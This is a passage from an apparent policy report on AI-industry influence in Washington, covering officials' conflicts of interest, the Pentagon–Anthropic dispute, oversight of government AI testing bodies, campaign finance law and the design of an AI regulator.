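The Revolving Door Project monitors corporate influence on the executive branch. Its profile *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Sacks negotiated a deal in May 2025 for the United Arab Emirates to buy 500,000 AI chips from American companies, including Nvidia. Sacks had an investment in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. The profile also notes that, weeks earlier, the controller of the Emirates' sovereign wealth fund had deposited $2 billion with World Liberty Financial, Trump's crypto company. If private interests influenced the deal, they may have been the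 president's rather than Sacks's. The administration could also have wanted the Emirates to rely on American chips instead of Chinese ones.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of Sacks's policies, told NPR that the conflicts bothered him less than Sacks's judgement. He may be right that the investments made little difference. Someone who had spent a career funding start-ups might well oppose AI regulation even under a stricter waiver or after selling every share.

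In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) announced that eight members of Congress were asking whether Sacks had exceeded his 130-day limit as a special government employee. Anyone who had worked four days a week since the inauguration would have passed that limit by then. Reuters reported that he left the post in March 2026 and told Bloomberg that his time in that role had ended.

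Sacks now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations but can't issue rules. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the council's 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI. One of them is Mark Zuckerberg (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*), whose company, Meta, also funds super PACs.

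Sacks also has closer links to Innovation Council Action than first appeared. The non-profit planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that, according to a Utah company filing, two of the group's three directors are senior executives at Craft. Craft said that it was not a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees could sit on non-profit boards in a personal capacity. The $100 million that the group promised to spend on the midterms never appeared, but the group registered a lobbyist in October.

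Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became the White House's lead on AI in October 2026, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). His task force includes Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz who now runs the government's personnel office. Sriram Krishnan, another former partner at the firm, helped shape the AI Action Plan and then left to start an outside institution for AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). A former job is a weaker conflict than a current investment, though venture capitalists often keep a share of their old firm's funds.

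### Elon Musk

Before the 2024 election, Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups that supported Trump, according to Birhane and colleagues. He then became a special government employee, like Sacks, and led a cost-cutting drive across federal agencies until May 2025. At the time, he owned the AI developer xAI and ran the rocket company SpaceX, which has since bought xAI.

Several of the agencies that Elon Musk could target for cost-cutting were also his customers. SpaceX does billions of dollars' worth of business with the Defense Department and the Space Force, including a $4.16 billion Space Force deal in May 2026 (Levinthal, 2026, *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor*). NASA pays SpaceX to fly astronauts, and the Pentagon buys AI from xAI.

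Musk had a clear conflict of interest because he could influence the budgets and staffing of agencies that were paying his companies. It is much harder to show that his donations or his government job won the contracts. SpaceX was already a major government supplier before 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got contracts of the same size.

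Other officials have smaller interests in Musk's businesses. Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX shares when the company went public in June 2026. The Army told Levinthal that Obadal had used an ordinary online brokerage, as any member of the public could. The Army has no contracts with SpaceX, so he is unlikely to make decisions that affect the shares.

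### Gifts to Trump's inauguration

Amazon, Google and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural committee after he won the 2024 election. Birhane and colleagues describe these as gifts to his campaign, but companies can't legally give to federal candidates. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Trump abandoned a tradition of limiting inaugural donations and made his inauguration "an open invitation for corporate bribery". It says the AI industry then got clear policy benefits from its spending.

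Favourable policy came quickly. Trump signed an order to remove barriers to American AI on 23 January 2025, three days after the inauguration, according to the official memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The order replaced President Biden's order on AI safety. The AI Action Plan followed in July, with more than 90 proposals to speed up AI development, build infrastructure and promote American AI abroad, according to *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025).

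The inauguration gifts are a poor explanation for the general direction of Trump's AI policy. The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, months before anyone could give to the inauguration. Trump had also chosen Sacks about a week before the gifts from Meta and Amazon became public. The new policies helped companies that gave nothing as much as those that gave $1 million.

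Donors could still have bought leniency in their own cases. Birhane and colleagues report that the administration halted oversight of Meta's alleged misuse of people's financial data and stopped or dropped hundreds of other cases against companies. Inaugural committees have to disclose their donors, so a researcher could check whether agencies dropped cases against donors more often than similar cases against other companies. If they dropped, say, 60% of cases against donors and 30% of the others, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than the timing of a policy that Trump had already promised.

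### The US and UK testing bodies

The government bodies that test AI models depend on developers for access, although they don't receive political donations. Testing is voluntary in the United States, so the small Commerce Department centre that does it can examine only what developers agree to show. Neither that centre nor the UK AI Security Institute can block a release, and the UK institute also relies on developers for early access to their models.

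The kind of access a tester gets matters as much as whether they get any. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that national institutes often see less of a model than the developer's own testers do. Mehta proposes a score that weights each hour of testing by the tester's independence and level of access. An hour with full access to a model's internal workings counts as 1, while an hour of only sending it questions and reading its answers counts as 0.2.

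The weights are only illustrative, but they show how much poor access can lower a team's score. A fully independent government team with poor access scores 100 for spending 500 hours questioning a model. The developer's own staff, with full access but an independence weight of 0.3, would score 150 for the same number of hours. The people with the clearest conflict of interest would therefore contribute more to the score than the government does.

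According to Mehta, neither the US testing centre nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces export controls, can require developers to report AI incidents. In September 2026 several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that includes internal and external reviews of their work. The accord may lead to more testing, but a company that dislikes the results can leave it more easily than it could ignore a law.

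Government testers have a reason to avoid upsetting developers, because a harsh report could mean less access to the next model. Developers also have reasons to cooperate, since a government test can reassure customers and refusing one might encourage Congress to make testing compulsory.

People also move between the two bodies and the few companies whose models they test. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became the UK institute's chief scientist. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American centre, later joined Anthropic. These moves don't show that either person favoured a developer, and a testing body with nobody from the industry might not know what to look for. But the prospect of a job can affect technical judgements, as the study of patent examiners found.

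General rules on officials' finances and later employment apply to staff at both bodies. Mehta suggests that developers' technical staff could take turns serving on the teams that would respond to reports of dangerous models. They would have to withdraw from some cases, and each team would be independent of the company whose report it was handling.

The US centre also needs independence from the White House, because its officials were recently asked to report there informally. Stronger legal powers over developers would not protect the centre from a president who wanted a favourable result for a political ally or an unfavourable one for a company he disliked.

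### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models when the two disagreed over how the military could use them. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label used to keep suppliers out of defence work.

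Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described his shock at learning how much the department relied on Anthropic and realising that it could lose access (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). A military that depends on one supplier has good reason to worry if that supplier disagrees with it about acceptable uses. In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, since the company might change how they behaved.

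A federal appeals court upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). But in August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

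The government's concern about relying on one company is reasonable, but it could have reduced that reliance by hiring more suppliers or letting the contract end. The security argument is also hard to limit to Anthropic, because any developer that controls its own models can change them. The government might answer that Anthropic was a greater risk because it had said there were things it would not allow. But that would make it difficult to tell a security judgement from punishment for what the company said.

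Michael had financial interests in Anthropic's competitors. He held stock in Perplexity while he led the public campaign against Anthropic, Gizmodo reported, citing The Lever. Perplexity is only partly a rival, because it has also offered Anthropic's models to its customers. Michael also owned shares in xAI, which competes more directly with Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reported that he made $24 million by selling those shares, which had been worth $1 million when he took office. Both figures may be imprecise, because federal disclosure forms usually give values in broad ranges.

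The Pentagon says Michael complied with all ethics laws. His financial interests are still a reason to have someone else make decisions about Anthropic, but they don't prove that he acted for money. The dispute over weapons and surveillance was real, and an official with no shares could have taken the same position.

There is no good evidence that political donations caused the dispute. The Brockmans had given money to MAGA Inc., and Anthropic had funded Public First Action. But the government's stated reasons concern control of the models, and the California court found retaliation for speech, not for donations. Political hostility may still have made a compromise harder.

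### Donations as protection

Whatever the Pentagon's motives were, the case could still affect how other companies donate. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of a government penalty that would cost it $2 billion. If a $25 million gift to the president's super PAC would cut that chance to 8%, the gift would save the company an expected $40 million, so it is worth making even if the company wants no change in policy and no official has asked for money.

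In models of influence by threat, companies frighten politicians, but officials can also frighten companies into donating, even without mentioning donations. The Pentagon's Emil Michael promised in October 2026 to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He may have had only security in mind, but a worried executive could still decide to donate. Large contracts can have the same effect, because a company that hopes for one doesn't want to be the only bidder that gave nothing.

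Donating for protection can leave every company worse off. If five developers each give $25 million and the government targets whichever has given least, they have spent $125 million in total and each faces the same risk as before, but none can safely be the first to stop donating.

The timing of a donation can hint at the donor's motive, which campaign finance records don't show. A donor who wants a particular law would likely fund candidates who support it before an election, while one who wants protection would likely give to whoever has power, even after the election. Inaugural gifts fit the second pattern because they can't affect who wins. The Brockmans gave equal sums to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., and could have had a different reason for each.

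Political donations may not buy lasting protection. Musk was among Trump's largest donors, but when they fell out in June 2025, Trump publicly suggested cancelling government contracts with Musk's companies. Anthropic does not appear to be buying protection, since after the designation it gave more money to Public First Action, whose policies the White House opposes.

A company can also try to protect itself by giving officials what they want. If a developer dropped its limits on surveillance because it feared losing government work, the public might be worse off. That would not be regulatory capture, because the pressure would come from the government, not the industry.

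## Legal limits on donations, lobbying and officials' interests

A company with a federal contract may be breaking the law if it donates to stay on good terms with the government, but the same donation from its president would usually be legal. US law has many gaps like this. Congress wrote most of the rules before AI developers existed, and the Supreme Court has since ruled out some of the more obvious ways to tighten them.

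### Disclosure

Courts accept disclosure rules more readily than limits. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down limits on corporations' independent election spending, but eight to one to keep the rules requiring spenders to identify themselves.

Even super PACs, which must name their donors, can legally delay doing so by timing their activity around filing deadlines. Campaign Legal Center describes one, Lead Left, that did this, so that voters in the primaries it was trying to influence could not learn who had funded it until afterwards.

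501(c)(4) non-profits leave a larger gap. Groups that don't reveal their donors spent a record $1.9 billion on the 2024 federal races, according to a Brennan Center estimate cited in *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit against the FEC. The DISCLOSE Act, which Senate Republicans have blocked several times since 2010, would make any group that spends more than $10,000 on elections name everyone who gave it $10,000 or more. The public might then learn who gave Public First Action the $50 million or more that has no known source. But the bill exempts donors who forbid the group to use their money on elections, and it would not cover advertising that only promotes a policy. Even under the bill, Build American AI could probably have run its $10 million campaign for federal preemption without naming its donors.

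Some states go further. Rhode Island requires outside groups to list their five largest donors on their advertisements, and a federal appeals court upheld the law in 2021. A federal version would need to do more, because Think Big's largest donor is its parent, Leading the Future, and that name would not tell voters where the money came from. Arizona voters approved a law in 2022 that addresses this problem by requiring groups to trace large donations back to the original donor.

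Opponents of disclosure say it exposes donors to harassment. The Supreme Court took this concern seriously in 2021, when it struck down a California rule that required charities to report their major donors to the state, which rarely used the information. In AI, the people most at risk may be employees, since some OpenAI staff have given to a political network that opposes the one their company's president supports. A $10,000 disclosure threshold would protect many of them and still reveal every donor who matters much to a super PAC.

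Some evidence suggests that disclosure affects voters. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found in an experiment that an attack advertisement from an unknown group worked better than one from a candidate, and that information about the group's donors reduced the advertisement's influence. Disclosure does much less to counter threats against legislators, because a legislator who fears Leading the Future already knows who funds it.

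### The Federal Election Commission in 2026

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC) has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation or approve a penalty. Since 1 May 2025, it has had too few commissioners to do either. In April 2026, it told a court that it could not authorise its own defence against a lawsuit.

At the start of December, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) had two commissioners, both Democrats. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. Staff have still published campaign finance reports, which is why the public knows what the AI super PACs received. The law remains in force, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes. But for almost all of the 2026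 campaign, nobody could impose a civil penalty on a super PAC that broke the rules.

A Senate committee approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on 1 December. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, expected the full Senate to vote on them on 7 December and thought they would probably be confirmed. The FEC would then have four commissioners, two from each party, and all four would have to agree on any decision, including one to investigate Leading the Future's payments to newly formed Delaware companies. Those payments began in late 2025, so the five-year deadline for acting on the earliest of them falls in late 2030.

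A full commission might not investigate either. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit that cites the Brennan Center allege that unknown donors used intermediaries to hide about $5 million spent on Georgia's 2020 Senate elections. The FEC had a quorum when it dismissed their complaint, and the plaintiffs say it gave no reason at the time.

### The federal contractor ban

Congress has barred federal contractors from giving money in federal elections since 1940. The ban starts when the government asks for bids or negotiations begin, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work is finished or the negotiations end. It covers both gifts to super PACs and a contractor's own independent expenditures, according to the FEC's guide *Federal government contractors (2024)*. The ban does not cover state or local elections, so a contractor could still fund state super PACs like those Meta supports.

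Three people with federal contracts, including the law professor Wendy Wagner, whose work on information capture appears earlier, challenged the ban in *Wagner v. FEC*. In 2015 the full federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld it. Courts accept limits on contributions more readily than limits on spending. A contribution limit can survive if it serves an important interest and is "closely drawn", meaning that it doesn't restrict political activity much more than necessary. According to the FEC's summary, the judges accepted that the ban helps to prevent bribery and to keep contracts going to the best bidder, and they relied on a long record of federal and state scandals. They also noted that the ban is temporary and leaves contractors free to take part in politics in other ways.

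The D.C. Circuit's 2015 judgment in *Wagner* covers only an individual contractor's gifts to candidates and parties, because two of the plaintiffs had finished their contracts. It does not decide whether the government can stop a company with a federal contract from giving to a super PAC. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes most limits on political money, argues that it can't, because courts have held that gifts to independent groups do not corrupt. It quotes the lower court in *Wagner*, which saw "substantial doubt" about any limit on super PAC gifts, including this one. A possible answer is that a contract is awarded to one company, so a corrupt trade over it is easier to arrange and more tempting than one over a general law.

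For now the FEC applies the ban to super PACs, though the penalties have been small. National Law Review reported that the first fine for such a gift was $34,000, for a contractor that had given $200,000. At the same rate, an AI developer that gave $10 million would pay $1.7 million. Campaign Legal Center's *Guarding Against Pay-to-Play in Federal Contracts* says that the FEC doesn't search filings for illegal gifts by contractors and leaves outside groups to find them.

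Those groups can't find gifts to a 501(c)(4) non-profit that keeps its donors secret. The ban probably covers some of these gifts, because the FEC's *Federal government contractors* says it applies to money given "to any person for any political purpose or use". That wording would cover a contractor's payment to a non-profit to attack a congressional candidate. It probably wouldn't cover a gift for lobbying or research, since the statute concerns federal elections. An unconditional gift, which the non-profit could use for any of these purposes, is harder to classify. Anthropic, which held a Pentagon contract, barred Public First Action from spending its gift on elections. That condition would help keep the gift lawful, whatever the company's reason for it.

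OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs, which may also reflect a legal obligation as much as a choice. But the ban on donations by federal contractors has a large loophole, because a contractor's parent company can give if it has enough money from other sources. The FEC found no reason to believe that the oil company Chevron had broken the law by giving to a super PAC while a subsidiary had federal contracts (Huldin 2021, *A Sign of Change or More of the Same?*). When the Pentagon announced its 2025 agreement with OpenAI, it named the recipient as OpenAI Public Sector LLC. If that company is truly separate, its parent might be free to donate.

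The best evidence that banning company donations protects public contracting comes from Lithuania, which banned all corporate political donations in 2012. *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, 2020) found that former donors' chances of winning a public contract then fell by about five percentage points compared with other companies'. However, Lithuania's ban was much broader than the American one and had no exception for parent companies.

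### One contract and three donors

Suppose an AI developer has a $200 million contract to build software for the Pentagon. The company, its president and its largest investor each want to give $10 million to a super PAC that supports congressional candidates.

While it holds a federal contract, the company can't give to the super PAC or buy its own advertisements supporting the candidates, and the super PAC may not ask it for money. If the company always wins a new contract before the old one ends, it may never be free to do either. It can run a committee funded by its employees, which Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* calls the lawful route, but such committees can give candidates only small sums. If a subsidiary holds the contract, the company can try to rely on the Chevron decision and give the super PAC the full $10 million.

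The president can give $10 million the same day, because the ban exempts officers who use their own money. The company must not reimburse the president, and the super PAC must report the president's name and employer. The law is less clear if the president is the company's only owner. *FEC Commissioners Evenly Split on Federal Contractor Question* (2017) reports that the FEC's commissioners split three to three on whether a contractor's sole owner could give, so they did not answer the question.

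An individual American investor can also give $10 million, since shareholders are exempt too, but a foreign investor can't. If the investor is another company, whether it can give depends on its own government contracts. Microsoft and Amazon, which are large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, both sell a great deal to the government.

So the super PAC gets $20 million of the $30 million, and an official who awards contracts would have nearly as much reason to be grateful to the developer as if all three had paid.

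### Bans on casinos and utilities

Some states ban donations from an entire industry, and often from its owners and executives. These bans usually apply to casinos, which need a state licence to operate. AI developers would be in a similar position if Congress created an agency to approve new models.

In 2002 Louisiana's supreme court upheld a ban on political donations from casinos. The state had an unusually strong case, because two years earlier a jury had convicted its former governor, Edwin Edwards, of extorting money from people who wanted casino licences.

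Courts have twice ruled against Pennsylvania's ban on political donations by casino owners and managers. The state supreme court struck it down in 2009 because the law's stated purpose was to prevent the influence of large donations, but it banned small ones too. Legislators then rewrote the purpose and kept the ban. In *Deon v. Barasch* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the state still had not shown why it needed a complete ban, when a limit on the size of donations might have been enough.

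Utilities also depend on regulators, who set their prices. Georgia bars the ones its Public Service Commission regulates from donating to political campaigns.

An AI donor ban would be easier to defend in court if it followed a scandal, set a cap of a few thousand dollars and applied only to companies that needed a licence. Legislators can write the cap and the licence condition into the law, but the AI industry has had no equivalent of the Edwards case. A state that waits for one will have a stronger defence, but its ban will come too late to prevent that scandal. Even a valid ban of this kind would be much easier to defend for gifts to candidates and parties than for gifts to super PACs.

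### Pay-to-play rules

Finance rules instead allow donations but bar the donor from some government business. In the early 1990s, banks that wanted to sell bonds for cities and states often donated to the officials who chose the banks. Since 1994, if a bank or its bond staff donate to an official with influence over that choice, the bank has had to wait two years before doing most of this work for the official's government. Staff can still give up to $250 per election to candidates they can vote for. The SEC introduced a similar rule for investment advisers in 2010.

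William Blount, an Alabama bond dealer who chaired the state's Democratic Party, argued that the bond rule violated his freedom of speech. The appeals court in Washington upheld the rule in *Blount v. SEC* (1995), even though it assumed the rule had to pass the strictest constitutional test. The record contained little proof that anyone had bought a particular contract, but the court said "no smoking gun is needed" when the conflict of interest is obvious and corruption would be easy to hide. In 2009 Blount pleaded guilty to bribing an Alabama official to get bond business.

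The rule seems to have worked. Butler, Fauver and Mortal (2009), in *Corruption, Political Connections, and Municipal Finance*, found that banks charged significantly higher fees in the years when they could donate to win business. Fees were higher only where officials could choose the bank by negotiation, and not where banks had to compete in sealed bids, which donations could do much less to influence.

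Under a rule like this, the president of the developer in the example could still give $10 million, but the company could not win new Pentagon contracts for two years. Connecticut goes further and bans donations from state contractors' executives, their spouses and their dependent children. A federal appeals court upheld that ban in 2010, after a scandal over contracts had forced out the governor, but struck down a matching ban on lobbyists' donations because lobbyists had played no part in the scandal. Covering spouses would matter in AI too. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, so a rule that covered only executives would have missed half of the couple's $25 million.

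Without changes, the finance rules would have little effect on AI donations. They mainly cover gifts to officials, whereas AI money goes to super PACs, where the courts protect donors most. Their penalty, a two-year suspension from government business, also deters only donors who want that business. It would not stop Andreessen and Horowitz from benefiting from the light regulation they want.

### Limits on super PACs

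A cap on gifts to super PACs would cover companies, executives and investors. Nearly 75% of Maine voters approved one in November 2024, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al. and Equal Citizens*. The Maine law limits what anyone can give a political committee for independent expenditures in state and local elections to $5,000 a year. A similar federal law would have cut Marc Andreessen's $25 million to $10,000, since he gave in two calendar years.

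The law has not been tested in practice. Two conservative political committees sued, and in July 2025 a federal judge permanently blocked the cap because of *Citizens United*. The state's supporters appealed. A federal appeals court heard arguments in Boston on 29 July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*), but no ruling had become public by early December. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* lists Andrew Woodson, now one of the two FEC nominees, among the lawyers on the Chamber's brief against the cap. Lawyers argue for their clients, so the brief may not reflect his own view, but he seems unlikely to want new limits.

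The legal dispute is about whether gifts to super PACs can lead to corruption. Equal Citizens (2025), a group that helped to write the Maine law, accepts that the government can limit political money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption, the exchange of money for an official favour, and that independent spending doesn't create that risk. But it rejects the conclusion in *SpeechNow* that gifts to fund such spending don't create the risk either, because a donor can trade the gift itself for a favour even if the group never speaks to the politician about its advertising.

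FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, paid nearly $60 million to a 501(c)(4) non-profit secretly controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the state's House of Representatives. Householder then pushed through a bailout worth more than $1 billion, and a jury convicted him of racketeering in 2023. Defenders of *SpeechNow* can reply that a group under a politician's control isn't independent, and that the conviction shows that bribery law already deals with such cases. But most donors are more careful than FirstEnergy was, and prosecutors have to prove a corrupt agreement, which enforcing a cap on donations doesn't require.

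Equal Citizens probably has the stronger argument but is less likely to win. The plaintiffs claimed that every federal appeals court to decide the question had rejected such limits, according to The Maine Wire (2025). The Supreme Court has never reviewed *SpeechNow*. A ruling for Maine would give it a strong reason to, but the Court has lately been removing limits. On 30 June 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, it struck down the limits on what political parties can spend in coordination with their candidates, overruling one of its earlier decisions. The law firm Skadden, in its summary *NRSC v. FEC* (2026), expects the ruling to make parties more attractive to donors but thinks super PACs will remain popular.

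Courts have also struck down limits in other states. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned Montana's 1912 ban on corporate election spending in 2012 without hearing arguments, and Alaska's supreme court struck down the state's limit on gifts to independent groups in 2021. A second Maine law bars election spending by companies that foreign governments partly own. It might have affected AI developers, several of which have taken money from Gulf sovereign wealth funds, but a federal judge permanently blocked important parts of it in 2026 (Erikson, 2026, *Free Speech For People's Statement on the Federal District Court of Maine's Decision*).

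Even under a valid cap, rich donors could still buy advertisements directly, as *Citizens United* and earlier rulings allow, so Andreessen could spend the $25 million himself. He would have to report it in his own name, so voters would learn more than they do from "American Mission". Limits on outside spending may affect who wins. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) compared states where *Citizens United* ended a ban on corporate election spending with states that had no ban, and found that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning state House seats by about four percentage points.

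### Free speech and the two AI networks

These rulings reflect the objection that a government shouldn't decide who may pay to speak about its conduct. A legislature that dislikes an industry's criticism could call the industry's donations corrupting and ban them. Voters may also want to hear from AI developers, who know more about their products than most of their critics.

Contractor bans and pay-to-play rules partly address this concern. They apply to a company because it does business with the government, regardless of its opinions, and the company can still publish, testify and lobby. But it does lose some ability to reach the public, because a press release reaches far fewer people than a $10 million advertising campaign. A cap is easier to defend than a ban because the donor can still show support.

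The Maine Wire reported a related complaint from opponents of Maine's cap, who said it silenced independent groups while party leaders could raise unlimited money. A seemingly neutral ban on donations by AI developers could also weaken one side much more than the other. If it covered non-profits, it would have stopped Anthropic's $40 million donation to Public First Action, which wants stronger AI safeguards. On the other side, Leading the Future's lead super PAC would have lost only Perplexity's $100,000, about 0.1% of its receipts, because nearly all the rest came from four individuals.

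Extending the restriction to executives and investors would correct most of the imbalance between the two networks. It would also restrict many more people, and courts would ask why a shareholder in an AI company can't donate when a film studio suing an AI company can. A cap on everyone's donations avoids that question and is the fairest of these measures, but it is also the one courts are most likely to strike down under current law.

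### Recusal, waivers and divestment

Congress can restrict officials more freely than it can restrict donors. The criminal statute from which David Sacks got waivers covers an official's own finances and those of the official's spouse, minor children, business partners and prospective employers. Officials with a conflict must withdraw from the matter (recusal) or give up the interest. The statute does not cover the president, the vice-president or members of Congress.

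Prosecutors have used the federal conflict-of-interest law in serious cases. Darleen Druyun, a senior buyer for the Air Force, negotiated a job with Boeing while she was handling its contracts, and in 2004 a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison. But many financial interests remain legal. Officials can hold up to $15,000 in a listed company and still decide that company's case. In 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 2,600 officials had disclosed investments in companies that were lobbying their agencies at the time.

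An agency can also waive the rule if it judges an interest so small that it is unlikely to affect the official's work. For members of advisory committees, it can instead grant a waiver if it decides that the need for their expertise outweighs the conflict. David Sacks's waivers show the weakness of this system, since the people who grant a waiver usually want the official to stay. A stronger system would require the holdings to be published with the waiver, and the waiver would expire unless someone outside the official's office renewed it.

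Selling the investment is a cleaner solution. An official who must sell shares can defer the capital gains tax by moving the money into government bonds or diversified funds, though this relief isn't available to temporary special government employees. Many of the most valuable AI stakes have been in private companies or venture capital funds, which are hard to sell quickly. If an official can't sell, the only alternative is recusal, but an AI adviser who withdraws from every decision that affects AI companies can't do the job. The government may have to choose someone with fewer investments for such a post.

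### Cooling-off periods and lobbying

Federal law lets most officials join a company they have dealt with but restricts what they can do there. Former officials can never represent the company before the government on a specific matter they worked on, such as a contract or investigation. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency, and the most senior must wait two. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members must wait one. All of them can usually still advise the colleagues who do the lobbying.

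A stricter rule for purchasing bars anyone who played a leading part in awarding or managing a contract worth more than $10 million from taking pay from that contractor for a year. It would apply to a Pentagon official who ran a large AI contract. Because testing isn't purchasing, it wouldn't apply to a government scientist who tested the same company's models for safety.

Congress could extend the rule to testers, who might favour likely employers as patent examiners did. The criminal statute doesn't apply until an official is discussing a job. But a specialist barred for a year from every developer whose models the agency tests might have nowhere suitable to work, and good candidates would avoid the agency. Paying testers for that year would remove much of the problem, and perhaps $200,000 each would be a small expense compared with the harm a biased judgement about a dangerous model could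 do.

Courts may object to longer bans. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled on free-speech grounds against Missouri's two-year lobbying ban for former legislators and their staff. Presidents can add restrictions for their own appointees through ethics pledges, but a successor can cancel them, as Trump did with Biden's on the first day of his second term.

Lobbying by everyone else has almost no limits, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. The Supreme Court has allowed disclosure requirements since 1954, and contractors may not use federal money to lobby for contracts. Requiring American lobbying reports to name the officials a company contacted would be a small reform, but it may be the most useful one. The European Commission already publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Records like those let campaigners count Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's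 meetings, but nobody can do the same for OpenAI's or Anthropic's meetings in Washington.

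## Designing a regulator that is harder to capture

Donation limits and lobbying records restrict what companies and individual officials can do. If Congress creates an AI regulator, it will also have to decide who funds the agency, who can dismiss its head and who else can see its evidence. Older agencies have tried most of the options, and each option they tried has failed in at least one agency.

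In their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School argue that capture comes in degrees and that good design can reduce it. Reducing capture is probably a more realistic aim than preventing it altogether.

### Pay and funding

An agency that can't judge a model for itself has to rely on what the developer tells it. Ordinary federal salaries top out at around $200,000, far below what a leading AI company pays an experienced researcher. Congress has dealt with smaller pay gaps by exempting agencies from the usual pay scale, as it did for bank regulators in 1989 and for the SEC in 2002, when the SEC was losing lawyers and accountants to private firms. No public salary will match shares in a successful AI developer, but better pay would keep some people in the job longer and make them less anxious to please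 a future employer.

If Congress votes on a regulator's budget every year, a company that fails to persuade the regulator can try to influence it through the committee that funds it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission is formally independent, but it lost more than half its staff between 1980 and 2007. When companies recalled millions of toys in 2007, many because of lead paint, the commission had one full-time toy tester.

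Industry fees spare a regulator the yearly fight over its budget but make it depend on the companies it regulates. In 1992 drug companies agreed to pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Reviews became much faster. The fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's drug programme, and the agency renegotiates the terms with the industry every five years. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to turn out to have serious safety problems. FDA staff disputed some of their data. If the finding is right, the deadlines may have done more harm than the fees.

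Funding a regulator through fees is more dangerous when companies can choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could move to another regulator by changing its type of charter. Washington Mutual supplied between 12% and 15% of the office's revenue. The bank collapsed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress then abolished the office.

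The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges its industry for most of its costs, but Congress sets its budget and a reactor owner can't choose a different regulator. An AI regulator could work the same way, with a compulsory fee set by a formula in law. With so few developers paying, one might still supply a third of the money, so the agency would need reserves to survive that company's failure or a long court case over its bill.

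### Outsiders and internal critics

Publishing an agency's meetings and reasons helps outsiders notice when it gives in to industry, but may not stop it from doing so. In 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers about Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and none accepted the main evidence that it worked. The FDA approved it the next year anyway. Because the advisers' votes were public, the approval caused an outcry, and a congressional investigation found that agency staff had worked unusually closely with the manufacturer and had failed to record dozens of contacts.

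According to Mehta, regulators who decide how much spare capital banks must hold have a public benchmark, based on how fast credit is growing compared with the economy. They can depart from it but must explain why in public. Mehta suggests a similar benchmark for how fast AI capabilities are growing. A regulator that relaxed its safeguards during a surge would then have to justify the decision, and a company that had asked for the change would find it harder to hide its role.

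In the early 1990s, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group access to all the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the same right as the regulator to take companies to court. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the agency. Because a company might manage to win over one group, they wanted other groups to be able to compete for the seat.

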